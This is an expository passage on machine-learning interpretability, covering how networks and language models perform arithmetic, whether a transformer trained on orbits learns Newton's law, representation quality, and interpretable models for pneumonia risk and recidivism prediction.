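A researcher's method of analysis can also hide a rule. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use all frequencies at once, with no readable pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this disorder came from a method of analysis suited to addition. Multiplication becomes addition if each nonzero number is written as a power of a suitable base, because the exponents add. Modulo 7, for instance, 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, so 4 × 5 is 3⁹, which equals 3³, or 6. When analysed using these exponents, the networks have a few clean frequencies and a Clock-like procedure.

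### A language model subtracts 68 from 226

Unlike these small networks, which did only arithmetic, general language models learn to predict the next token (a word, or a piece of a word or number) in ordinary text, and pick up any arithmetic incidentally. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four such models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their running example is "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158.

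They first looked for the circuit, the subset of the model's parts that accounts for its behaviour on arithmetic, using a technique called activation patching. They ran the model on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded its activations. Then they ran "226 − 68 =" but replaced the activation of one component with the recorded one. If the component matters, 158 should become less likely and 38, the answer to the other problem, more likely. They measured the effect as

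½ × [(P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158)]

where P is a probability before the swap and P\* the probability after it. If the swap cuts the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.2 and raises that of 38 from 0.001 to 0.003 (invented figures), the effect is ½ × (2 + 3) = 2.5. A swap that changes neither scores 0.

In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the final position, where neurons from layer 16 onward produced the answer. To test this circuit, Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside it with average activations. On a scale from 0 (every component averaged) to 1 (the intact model), the circuit scored 0.96 across the four operations. They used only problems that the model had answered correctly, so this result doesn't explain the model's errors.

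About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the later layers to do their part of the arithmetic, for a total of 3,200 neurons across 16 layers for each operation. Many responded to patterns that a person can name. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to an even first number, a particular remainder, or two identical numbers. Nikankin and colleagues call these patterns heuristics, and they classified 91% of the 3,200 neurons as implementing at least one. A neuron qualified if there was more than 60% overlap between the problems that activated it most and the problems that fit the pattern, so some matches could be loose. The researchers also based their list of patterns on looking at neurons, and they acknowledge that the categories reflect what people find recognisable.

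### How weak heuristics produce one answer

None of these heuristics can subtract. Together they can still single out 158, much as a few vague clues can identify one suspect. In this simplified version, four heuristics each add one point to every number that fits (only the first comes from the study):

| Candidate | From 150 to 180 | Even | Remainder 3 when divided by 5 | From 140 to 165 | Points |
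|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 153 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 160 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Every other number gets three points or fewer. Switching off the heuristic for even numbers makes 153 tie with 158. The real model has many more neurons, so losing one kind does less damage. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one heuristic type, accuracy on the problems it applies to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Switching off neurons from several heuristics that fit a particular problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from other heuristics.

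Problems the model got wrong had slightly more matching heuristic neurons than problems it got right, so a lack of heuristics doesn't explain the errors. The neurons matching the wrongly answered problems gave the right answer a little less support in total. Smolensky's soft constraints would fail in the same way.

Training also went differently than it did in the small network. Nikankin and colleagues looked at copies of Pythia-6.9B saved at various points in its training. Heuristics were already the main source of correct answers in the earliest copy that could do arithmetic well, and the final set built up gradually. They saw no sign that a rule was replacing the heuristics. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or stored answers.

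### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion from GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They used sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In all three models, they found that a number's internal representation is roughly a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles for remainders:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

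Each T is the number of steps in one turn of a circle. The helix has nine coordinates, two for each circle and one for the line, and the matrix C maps them into the model's much larger internal space.

36 and 59 can be added by adding their angles on each circle. On the ten-step circle, the angles are 216° and 324°. Their total is 540°, which is the same angle as 180°, so the last digit is 5. On the hundred-step circle, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, and their total of 342° corresponds to 95. The hundred-step circle would be enough if it were exact, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart. On the ten-step circle they are 36° apart, so noise is much less likely to change the last digit.

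According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds using the Clock algorithm. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, bring the helices for the two numbers to the final position. Neurons in layers 14–18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. They tested this with activation patching. At some layers, a nine-coordinate helix for the sum restored the correct answer better than a 27-coordinate general-purpose summary of the model's internal state.

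### Do the two accounts conflict?

Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models cannot by themselves explain their different findings. Much of the disagreement disappears once a wave is read as a heuristic. If a neuron's input is cos(2π(s − 95)/100), where s is the sum, and the neuron becomes active above 0.8, it will respond to sums from 85 to 105, and again from 185 up, where the wave repeats. An observer would call this a range heuristic. A neuron that follows a wave repeating every ten will look like a heuristic for the last digit, and one that follows a wave repeating every two will look like a heuristic for even or odd numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted such waves to the 4,587 most important neurons in GPT-J, and the fitted versions gave about 75% of the performance of the real ones.

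So the bag of heuristics may be the Clock viewed one neuron at a time. The two accounts still differ on whether the neurons jointly compute an intermediate result. In the Clock, early neurons build a representation of the sum that later neurons use. In the bag of heuristics, unrelated neurons each affect the scores of some answers, and the sum need not be represented anywhere before that. The patching results favour the Clock on this point. But Kantamneni and Tegmark say they do not know exactly how the model builds the helix for the sum. They suspect it uses trigonometric identities but could not isolate them, and a collection of heuristics could be doing that step.

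Nikankin and colleagues also studied four operations, with their most detailed work on Llama3-8B, while Kantamneni and Tegmark concentrated on addition in GPT-J. The helix mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. In GPT-J, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the same size for whole-number division and for multiplying by 1.5. GPT-J also represents numbers from 100 upward differently from smaller ones, which a general rule for addition would not require. The most defensible reading is that GPT-J adds small numbers using something like the Clock, built from neurons that look like heuristics, and that a bag of heuristics describes the other operations better.

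A third account fits between these two. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs, which map how a model's internal features influence one another, to trace how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) summarises the finding as two pathways, one coarse and one fine. The coarse pathway estimates the sum, and the fine one computes its last digit, 5, from 6 and 9. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate from 91 to 99 is enough to identify 95 as the answer. In the helix, the line and large circle play the coarse role and the small circles play the fine one. *Close enough?* (2026) reports a similar finding by Zhou and colleagues from 2024, that slow waves carried the approximate size of an answer and fast waves carried the remainders.

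### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

Llama-3 models seem to use the same kinds of heuristic for "7 + 5 =" as for a story about apples that requires the same sum. In July 2026, Naganna and colleagues gave three of these models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and compared the rankings. The overlap was greatest for the top 50–100 neurons in each layer and shrank as they added lower-ranked ones, so the formats share a small core of neurons. These shared neurons also tended to implement the same kinds of heuristic in all three formats.

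They then took calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected most of the errors, and more than 97% of those in addition and subtraction. Naganna and colleagues infer that the model fails because the shared circuit is in the wrong state, rather than because each format has its own circuit. That is plausible, but the successful run already contains the correct answer by those layers, so copying the activations may simply supply the answer. The original mistake could have come earlier, when the model was extracting the numbers from the story.

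*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found another kind of reuse. When asked for the month five months after October, Llama-3.1-8B first adds 10 and 5 in base ten and then converts 15 to March. A small network trained on that task would instead add on a circle of twelve. Llama uses the same adder for days and hours, and 28 neurons write the waves that the adder uses. A heuristic that works for symbols, stories, code and calendars is much more general than a local exception, even if it covers only part of the number range.

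### Algorithm or bag of heuristics?

Rotating the ten-step circle in the model's representation of a sum would test the two accounts better than finding more readable neurons, which both accounts predict. If the later layers use that circle, rotating it three steps should change 95 to 98 and leave the tens digit unchanged, for every pair of numbers that adds up to 95. If the neurons are a loose collection, the edit should work for some pairs and produce nonsense for others.

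Errors also help show how a network does arithmetic. *Close enough?* describes work by Wen and colleagues on sums of around ten digits, in which the typical mistake was a digit off by one. They trace it to noise that pushes an internal signal for the carry over a boundary. A general procedure fails this way when its parts are imprecise. Errors confined to certain ranges of numbers, with accurate answers on either side, would instead point toward local heuristics.

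What researchers find may also vary between models for accidental reasons. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and found that whether circles appear depends on how numbers are split into tokens. When an answer spans several tokens, the model has to add modulo 1,000 for each one, and this produces circles. When the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and which one a model adopts depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts its weights.

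*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes making heuristics the basic unit of analysis instead of treating them as the alternative to an algorithm. It defines a heuristic as a simple, local, understandable function learned from data, and suggests that a single run of a network might break down into between a thousand and a million of them. An algorithm would then be a particular arrangement of heuristics. The essay acknowledges three weaknesses in this idea. Anything can be broken down into heuristics if their number is unlimited, so the claim can be tested only if it adds that people will understand the result. Simple heuristics are also easier to find than complex structures, which biases the evidence in their favour. Finally, a list of the heuristics behind one output may not show what the model would do with a different input.

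The essay also cites an objection whose title calls interpretability "not composable", meaning that readable parts need not make a readable whole. GPT-J's addition shows how serious this problem is. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula for a neuron has 27 adjustable numbers, so their account of 4,587 neurons contains about 124,000. A table of the correct answers to all 10,000 sums takes only about 76,000 bits. Even at one bit per number, the neuron-by-neuron account is longer than the table, although each neuron is easy to describe.

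"It returns a + b" is far shorter, but GPT-J gets only 80.5% of these sums right. Adding a list of its roughly 1,950 errors, each with the wrong answer it gave, brings the total to about 22,000 bits if the wrong answers fall in the same range as the right ones. The rule and the list together make the shortest of the three accounts and the easiest to use, but they don't explain any of the errors, so a researcher who wants to explain one still has to examine the neurons.

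## Does accurate prediction show that a model has found the underlying law?

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, but it did not explain the shape of the orbits or apply to anything else. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from laws of motion and gravitation that also cover falling objects and tides. Both theories give nearly the same position for Mars next month, so a correct prediction cannot show which theory someone is using. Likewise, a trained network's accurate predictions cannot show whether it has found the underlying law.

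### A network trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which they knew the law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, they used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million sequences, each recording the positions of a sun and up to ten planets at regular intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position in each sequence. Each coordinate ranged from −50 to 50 times the distance between the Earth and the sun. Because the transformer worked with tokens, they divided this range into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and gave each bin its own token.

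The predictions for solar systems outside the training data had an R² above 0.9999. R² measures how much of the variation in the true values the predictions account for, and its maximum is 1.

Under Newton's laws, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of bodies determine how they will move. Vafa and colleagues call this set of facts the state. A network that computes the state to predict orbits should be able to use it for other tasks, such as finding the force on a planet, after training on only a few examples.

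### The inductive bias probe

The inductive bias probe tests for a candidate state by looking at how a network extends a few examples to new cases. The researcher invents many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state, briefly trains a fresh copy of the network on each one, and gives all the copies the same new inputs. The probe measures whether the copies respond alike to inputs with the same state and differently to inputs with different states. It does not score the copies for accuracy, because several ways of extending the invented answers may be equally valid.

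The simplest test concerns a walker on a line of numbered positions who starts at 1 and can move left, move right or stay. The state is the walker's current position. Suppose that four datasets each assign 0 or 1 to every position at random, and that four copies of a network then give these answers (the figures are invented):

| Moves | Final position | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
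| Right, right, left | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, stay, stay | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, right, stay | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Vafa and colleagues use two measures:

R-IB = P(same answer | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

R-IB measures how often the network gives the same answer for sequences that end at the same position. The first two sequences do, and three of the four copies give them the same answer, so R-IB is 0.75. D-IB measures how often the network gives different answers for sequences that end at different positions. The third sequence gets the same answer as the first from two copies and the same answer as the second from three. That makes five matches out of eight comparisons, so D-IB is 0.375. The probe needs both measures because a network that always answered 1 would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0. Two different positions share a random label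 half the time, so even a perfect network would have a D-IB of about 0.5. The published scores use a scale on which 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to networks trained on walks along five positions and to others trained on the board game Othello. The table gives the scores for a transformer and for an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time. For comparison, it includes networks that went through the probe with random starting weights and no earlier training:

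| Network and task | R-IB, trained | R-IB, random start | D-IB, trained | D-IB, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, line | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| LSTM, line | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Transformer, Othello | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| LSTM, Othello | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

In the line task, every trained network's top choice was always a legal move, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting positions. The LSTM scored much higher after training on the same kind of data, so the network's design matters as well as the data.

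Answers about orbits are continuous numbers, so the probe compares the network with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state. If the oracle's answers for two orbits are close, the network's should be too. Across 100 small datasets, the network gave similar answers for orbits with very different states and different answers for orbits with very similar states.

### Five samples, five wrong laws

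Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues gave the network the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits of our solar system, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 9,000 other systems and tested it on 1,000 more.

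A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its mass, so the network could not have inferred that mass from positions alone. To make up for this, the training data also included the force at two points in every test orbit. Anyone who knows the law needs only one of these forces to calculate the other, because doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

To find out what law the predictions followed, Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. It returned a different formula for each of five random samples of solar systems:

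| Sample | Force proportional to | Includes distance? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) | Yes |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) | No |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | No |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | Yes |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) | No |

When the search used an oracle's predictions instead of the model's, it found the correct law in every sample, so the method works when the predictions follow a law. When the model was trained on simpler data, consisting of pairs of bodies with similar masses, the search still returned an incorrect law, m₁/eʳ.

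Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates from its data as if it had a different law for each sample. The network probably doesn't contain the formulas that symbolic regression produced. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, and when no short formula fits well, the best-fitting one will vary from sample to sample. The result is good evidence that the network lacked a single law of force, but weak evidence that it had five separate laws.

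### Enough of the board to list the legal moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on an 8 × 8 board, and the state is the whole board. The networks were trained on 20 million games written as lists of moves, and their first choice of move was legal about 90% of the time. But in the probe, this training made the transformer no better at treating move lists that lead to the same board alike, and worse at telling different boards apart.

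Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were treating boards as equivalent when the boards allowed the same next moves. When they trained one network to output the board itself, it often got some pieces wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right set of legal moves. The probe also supported their suspicion, because all five kinds of network gave two different boards the same answer more often if the boards allowed the same moves.

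This does little harm when the only task is naming a legal next move. Similarly, a loan model that learns only from approvals and refusals gains little accuracy by distinguishing an applicant with low debts from one whose large reserves make up for high debts. It can predict both decisions correctly and still be a poor starting point for a different task, such as predicting which applicant could cope with losing a job. In Othello, the networks with better probe scores also did better when retrained to answer new questions about the board, such as which player had more pieces.

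### The reply: ellipses and forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure on orbits to the 7,000 bins. Each bin started training as a random list of 768 numbers, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were close together. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, the best weighted sum of a bin's numbers predicted its position with an R² of only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit turned into four blurred clusters. Gravity depends on distance, so a network with such a poor map of space has little chance of finding the law.

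More bins make the problem worse. In smaller experiments with simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

Vafa and colleagues had tried the obvious remedy, giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and found that it worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small errors that grow over a long stretch of orbit, as each prediction becomes an input for the next, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, the version with ordinary numbers beat the one with bins at every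 dataset size.

The repaired network still did not learn Newton's law when it was given 100 past positions. Its internal activity instead encoded the dimensions and orientation of the orbit's ellipse. It seemed to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it, as Kepler would have done.

Newton's method needs only the last two positions. Over one short unit of time,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration

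A planet that has moved from 10 to 13 would reach 16 if nothing pulled on it. If it reaches 15 instead, the pull accounts for the difference. Liu and colleagues therefore limited the network to two positions and measured how well a weighted sum of its internal activity could recover the force and the ellipse:

| Positions the network could see | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
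| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

In this experiment, the network given 100 positions had not found the force, but its predictions were more accurate because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise.

The reply supports the finding about the original network and shows that the failure does not extend to transformers in general. But it is a narrower test than the first one. Every orbit had the same sun, so the force per unit of mass depended only on the planet's position. Liu and colleagues also didn't run the inductive bias probe, and being able to read a force from a network's activity does not show that the network could apply it to a new task. A network that predicts accurately from two positions has to contain something close to the acceleration, so restricting the network to two positions accounts for much of the result.

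Whether a model learns the underlying law therefore seems to depend on design choices, including some that reflect knowledge of that law. Liu and colleagues argue that their restrictions are general and assume little about the particular law, but they chose a limit of two positions because Newton's equation needs two. Vafa and colleagues likewise cite a network that recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data after its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion. Nobody has an equivalent equation for borrowers, so a lender would not know which restriction to impose.

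A network that misses Newton's law may still have learned a general rule rather than a collection of exceptions. The ellipse is a short general rule that describes every orbit in the experiment with a few adjustable numbers. It would fail in other kinds of cases, such as when a large neighbour pulls a planet off its ellipse.

### The same picture from two different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still differ in how easily they can learn something new. The paper proposes that ordinary training tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation", in which the network handles one regularity with several separate pieces (fractured) and pieces that should be independent affect one another (entangled). The opposite is a unified factored representation,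 in which each regularity appears once and separate features stay separate.

The function y = |x|, which is symmetric around zero, makes the difference easy to see. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, build it by hand from two neurons, so that one weight, k, controls both sides. A fractured version could have a separate weight for each side:

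Unified: y = k × (max(0, x) + max(0, −x))

Fractured: y = k₁ × max(0, x) + k₂ × max(0, −x)

With every weight at 1, the unified and fractured versions give identical outputs. If training on positive numbers alone then lowers the slope to 0.25, by changing k in the unified version and k₁ in the fractured one, both give 0.5 at x = 2. At x = −2, the unified version also gives 0.5, but the fractured one still gives 2. The fractured version gave the right outputs before this training without having the symmetry as a rule.

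Kumar and colleagues draw their main evidence from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents of the next generation. A small network drew each picture by turning the coordinates of every pixel into a colour. The picture therefore shows everything the network does, and researchers can also display each neuron's activity as a picture.

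One of these Picbreeder networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network with the same structure to reproduce the picture, starting from random weights and using gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to lower the loss. The second network draws the same picture, but its neurons behave differently. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the copy, symmetry appears only at the final output, and changing any weight distorts the picture.

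Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the order of learning. The ancestors of the Picbreeder skull acquired symmetry between the 20th and 36th steps, long before they looked like a skull, and later changes built on it. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture. The breeding algorithm alone does not seem to explain the result, because in an earlier study it produced much more bloated networks when used to reproduce fixed target pictures without people choosing.

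It is unclear how far this generalises. Each network learned a single picture, and the task did not reward using the symmetry. Kumar and colleagues ask whether training on many skulls would unify a network's representations of the two sides. Gradient descent can arrive at one procedure for all cases, at least with a penalty on large weights, as it did in the network that learned to add on a clock face. Kumar and colleagues accept that a similar process might repair fractured representations elsewhere.

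Kumar and colleagues' evidence about large models is only suggestive. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese it answered 10 every time instead of 9. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It may have learned one procedure for counting anything, or seen enough examples to cover animals separately, and its answers are consistent with both. They also cite the disputed bag-of-heuristics findings on arithmetic.

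### Retraining and regularity

If a unified representation matters, it should affect how a network learns something new. Lehman and Stanley tested this by retraining networks on one region of a picture, first to open the skull's mouth and then to close it again, for 30 rounds. They measured the damage to the rest of the picture. The Picbreeder network kept the face intact, while the ordinarily trained network's face gradually deteriorated.

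The unified networks' advantage depended on what they had to learn. When the new target was an X painted on one side of the skull, both kinds of network damaged the rest of the picture. For y = |x|, the unified network needed several small steps to change its slope from 1 to 0.25 without damage, and it had no advantage when the new target was a sawtooth. A general rule helps a network learn new data that follow the rule, but learning a local exception can disrupt it. Lehman and Stanley had to use unified networks built by hand or taken from Picbreeder, because ordinary training does not reliably produce them.

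Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to change that with an extra term in the loss. A second network compresses the main network's internal activity into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. Regular patterns survive this better than irregular ones, so the main network minimises

total loss = task loss + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets how strongly the error counts. The neurons of a network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular patterns.

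Sheppard and colleagues then tested whether the method makes a network grok division modulo 97 sooner. Combined with a penalty on large weights, the fastest version grokked in about one-twelfth as many training steps as a network with the penalty alone. Without the penalty, the extra term could cut the number of steps by a factor of more than 100. However, each step requires more computation because there are two networks to run. Modular division has one exact rule that covers every case, so the experiment does not show whether the method would help with data that have many real exceptions.

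### One rule per demonstration

Language models can also state a rule in words, which gives researchers another way to investigate how a model reached a correct answer. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on 480 puzzles made of coloured grids. These models write out intermediate reasoning before answering. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

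When o3 received the grids as tables of numbers, it got 75.6% of the answers right, compared with 73% for people who saw pictures. But for about 27% of its correct answers, o3 gave a rule that was wrong or missed the idea behind the puzzle. The figure for people was about 7%, although roughly 19% of their rules were missing or too unclear to classify.

Some of the models' rules were lists of cases, one for each demonstration. In a puzzle about completing a shape, o3 linked each result to the number of coloured cells in that demonstration and ignored the grey template that showed the finished shape. Such a rule gives the right answer to a new case only by luck. Other rules relied on the arbitrary numbers that stood for colours. Gemini, for instance, sorted shapes by size and then by colour number.

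Low accuracy can also mislead. When o3 received the puzzles as pictures, it stated the intended rule in 40.0% of cases but got only 29.2% of the grids right, because it often found the rule and then failed to draw the result. The models' stated rules matched their answers more than 90% of the time, so the rules are useful evidence of how the models solved the puzzles, but a model could still state a rule that fits its answer without having used it.

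Beger and colleagues tested only models from 2025. Accuracy has since risen on ARC-AGI-1, a harder test of the same kind. An early version of o3 scored 88% on it at a high-effort setting, and Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% (ARC Prize Foundation, *Claude Opus 5*, July 2026). Those scores count only correct grids, so they don't show whether newer models still state a separate rule for each demonstration.

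## How much accuracy is lost when decisions about people are held to a few rules?

The designers of the grid puzzles knew the rule behind each one, but nobody knows a rule that determines which patients will die of pneumonia or which defendants will commit another crime. Models that predict these outcomes usually learn from tables with a row for each person and a column for each fact. Researchers can't compare such a model with the true rule, but they can measure how much accuracy it loses when they restrict it to a form a person can read.

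### Why asthma looked protective

In the mid-1990s, an American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of patients they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

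Another method in the project learned readable rules, and one of them was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home the people whose survival depended on that treatment.

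The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For instance, pregnant women might also have received extra care, and the networks might have learned to treat them as safe to send home. The project went ahead with logistic regression, where correcting the mistake meant changing one weight.

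Testing the networks on more patients would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care. In his slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) notes that a model scores better on the test by learning such patterns. He adds that the unrepaired model is good for a health insurer, though not for choosing treatment. An insurer wants to know what happens to patients under the care they normally get. A rule can be short, general and accurate on new cases, as the asthma rule was, and still be unsafe to act on.

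### Correcting one term

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model, the type that gives each feature its own curve and can add terms for pairs of features. They had 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% had died, and 46 facts about each. The model computes

score = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where fⱼ is the curve for feature j and fᵢⱼ is a term for features i and j together. Training fits the curves first and then looks for pairs that explain the remaining errors. The final model kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which made 56 terms in all. A reader can plot each one as a graph or a coloured map.

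The model found the asthma pattern again, this time as a graph that anyone could see. The formula 1/(1 + e^−score) converts a score to a probability, so the effect of an edit is easy to calculate. For a patient whose other terms bring the score to −2.2, with invented values for asthma, the choices are:

| Asthma term | Score | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3, as learned | −2.5 | 7.6% |
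| 0, term removed | −2.2 | 10.0% |
| +0.3, redrawn by a doctor | −1.9 | 13.0% |

Removing the asthma term from the trained model leaves every other curve unchanged. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not raise or lower predictions overall. Deleting the asthma column from the data and retraining is riskier. Caruana and colleagues warn that the remaining curves can change when a related feature is removed, and a feature such as wheezing might then reproduce part of the asthma pattern.

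The model makes the error easy to find and remove, but doctors cannot estimate the corrected value from the data because hardly any asthmatic patients in the file received ordinary care. They have to judge how dangerous asthma would be without intensive treatment.

In the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared protective, probably for the same reason. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s network had probably learned such patterns too. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based system, though easy to inspect, had no rules about chest pain or heart disease.

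### What the readable model cost

Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. They trained on 195,901 patients with 3,956 facts each. Their comparison includes random forests, which average many decision trees, and boosted trees, which add trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones:

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
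|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| One curve per feature | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Curves and pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs was essentially as accurate as the models that nobody can read, but it consists of 56 graphs rather than a few rules. Rules usually divide a number into ranges, as medical experts had done for age (69–72, 73–75 and so on) and the other measurements. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model these ranges instead of the exact numbers, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

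### Predicting rearrest from two facts

American courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. It uses 137 facts about each person, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* (2019), and its maker keeps the calculation secret. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, compared it with much simpler models on 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS was correct for 65.4% of defendants, and a logistic regression using seven facts was correct for 66.6%. A logistic regression using only age and the number of previous convictions was almost exactly as accurate as COMPAS.

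Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues went further and replaced the weighted sum with rules. Their algorithm, CORELS, produced this list from the same data:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18–20, predict a new offence within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21–23 and has two or three previous offences, predict a new offence.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three previous offences, predict a new offence.
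4. Otherwise, predict none.

CORELS searches for the list that minimises

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of a rule. With λ at 0.01, a rule has to correct at least 1% of all cases to earn its place. Earlier methods also found accurate lists, but they could not show that no better one existed. CORELS proves that its list is the best available for the chosen price and the chosen set of conditions. *Learning certifiably optimal rule lists for categorical data* (2019) gives its average accuracy on new cases as 66.5%, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. Both figures varied by almost two points between test samples, so the half-point difference means little.

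These results reflect the difficulty of predicting rearrest as much as the limits of rules. Predicting that nobody will be rearrested is right for 52% of these defendants. The rule list is right for 66.5%, and COMPAS does no better with far more information. The list leaves 335 exceptions in every 1,000 cases. Encoding them takes about 925 bits in Quinlan and Rivest's code, compared with 1,000 bits to record every outcome without the rules. The rules describe the model completely and readably, but they capture very little of what determines who is arrested again.

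The Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, had a similar result with much richer data. The organisers had followed 4,242 families from a child's birth and recorded nearly 13,000 variables by the time the child was nine. They gave 160 teams these data and, for half of the families, six outcomes at age 15. The teams had to predict the same outcomes for the other half. The best models had an R² of about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, which included eviction. A regression on four variables did only slightly worse.

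### Where a more complex model helps

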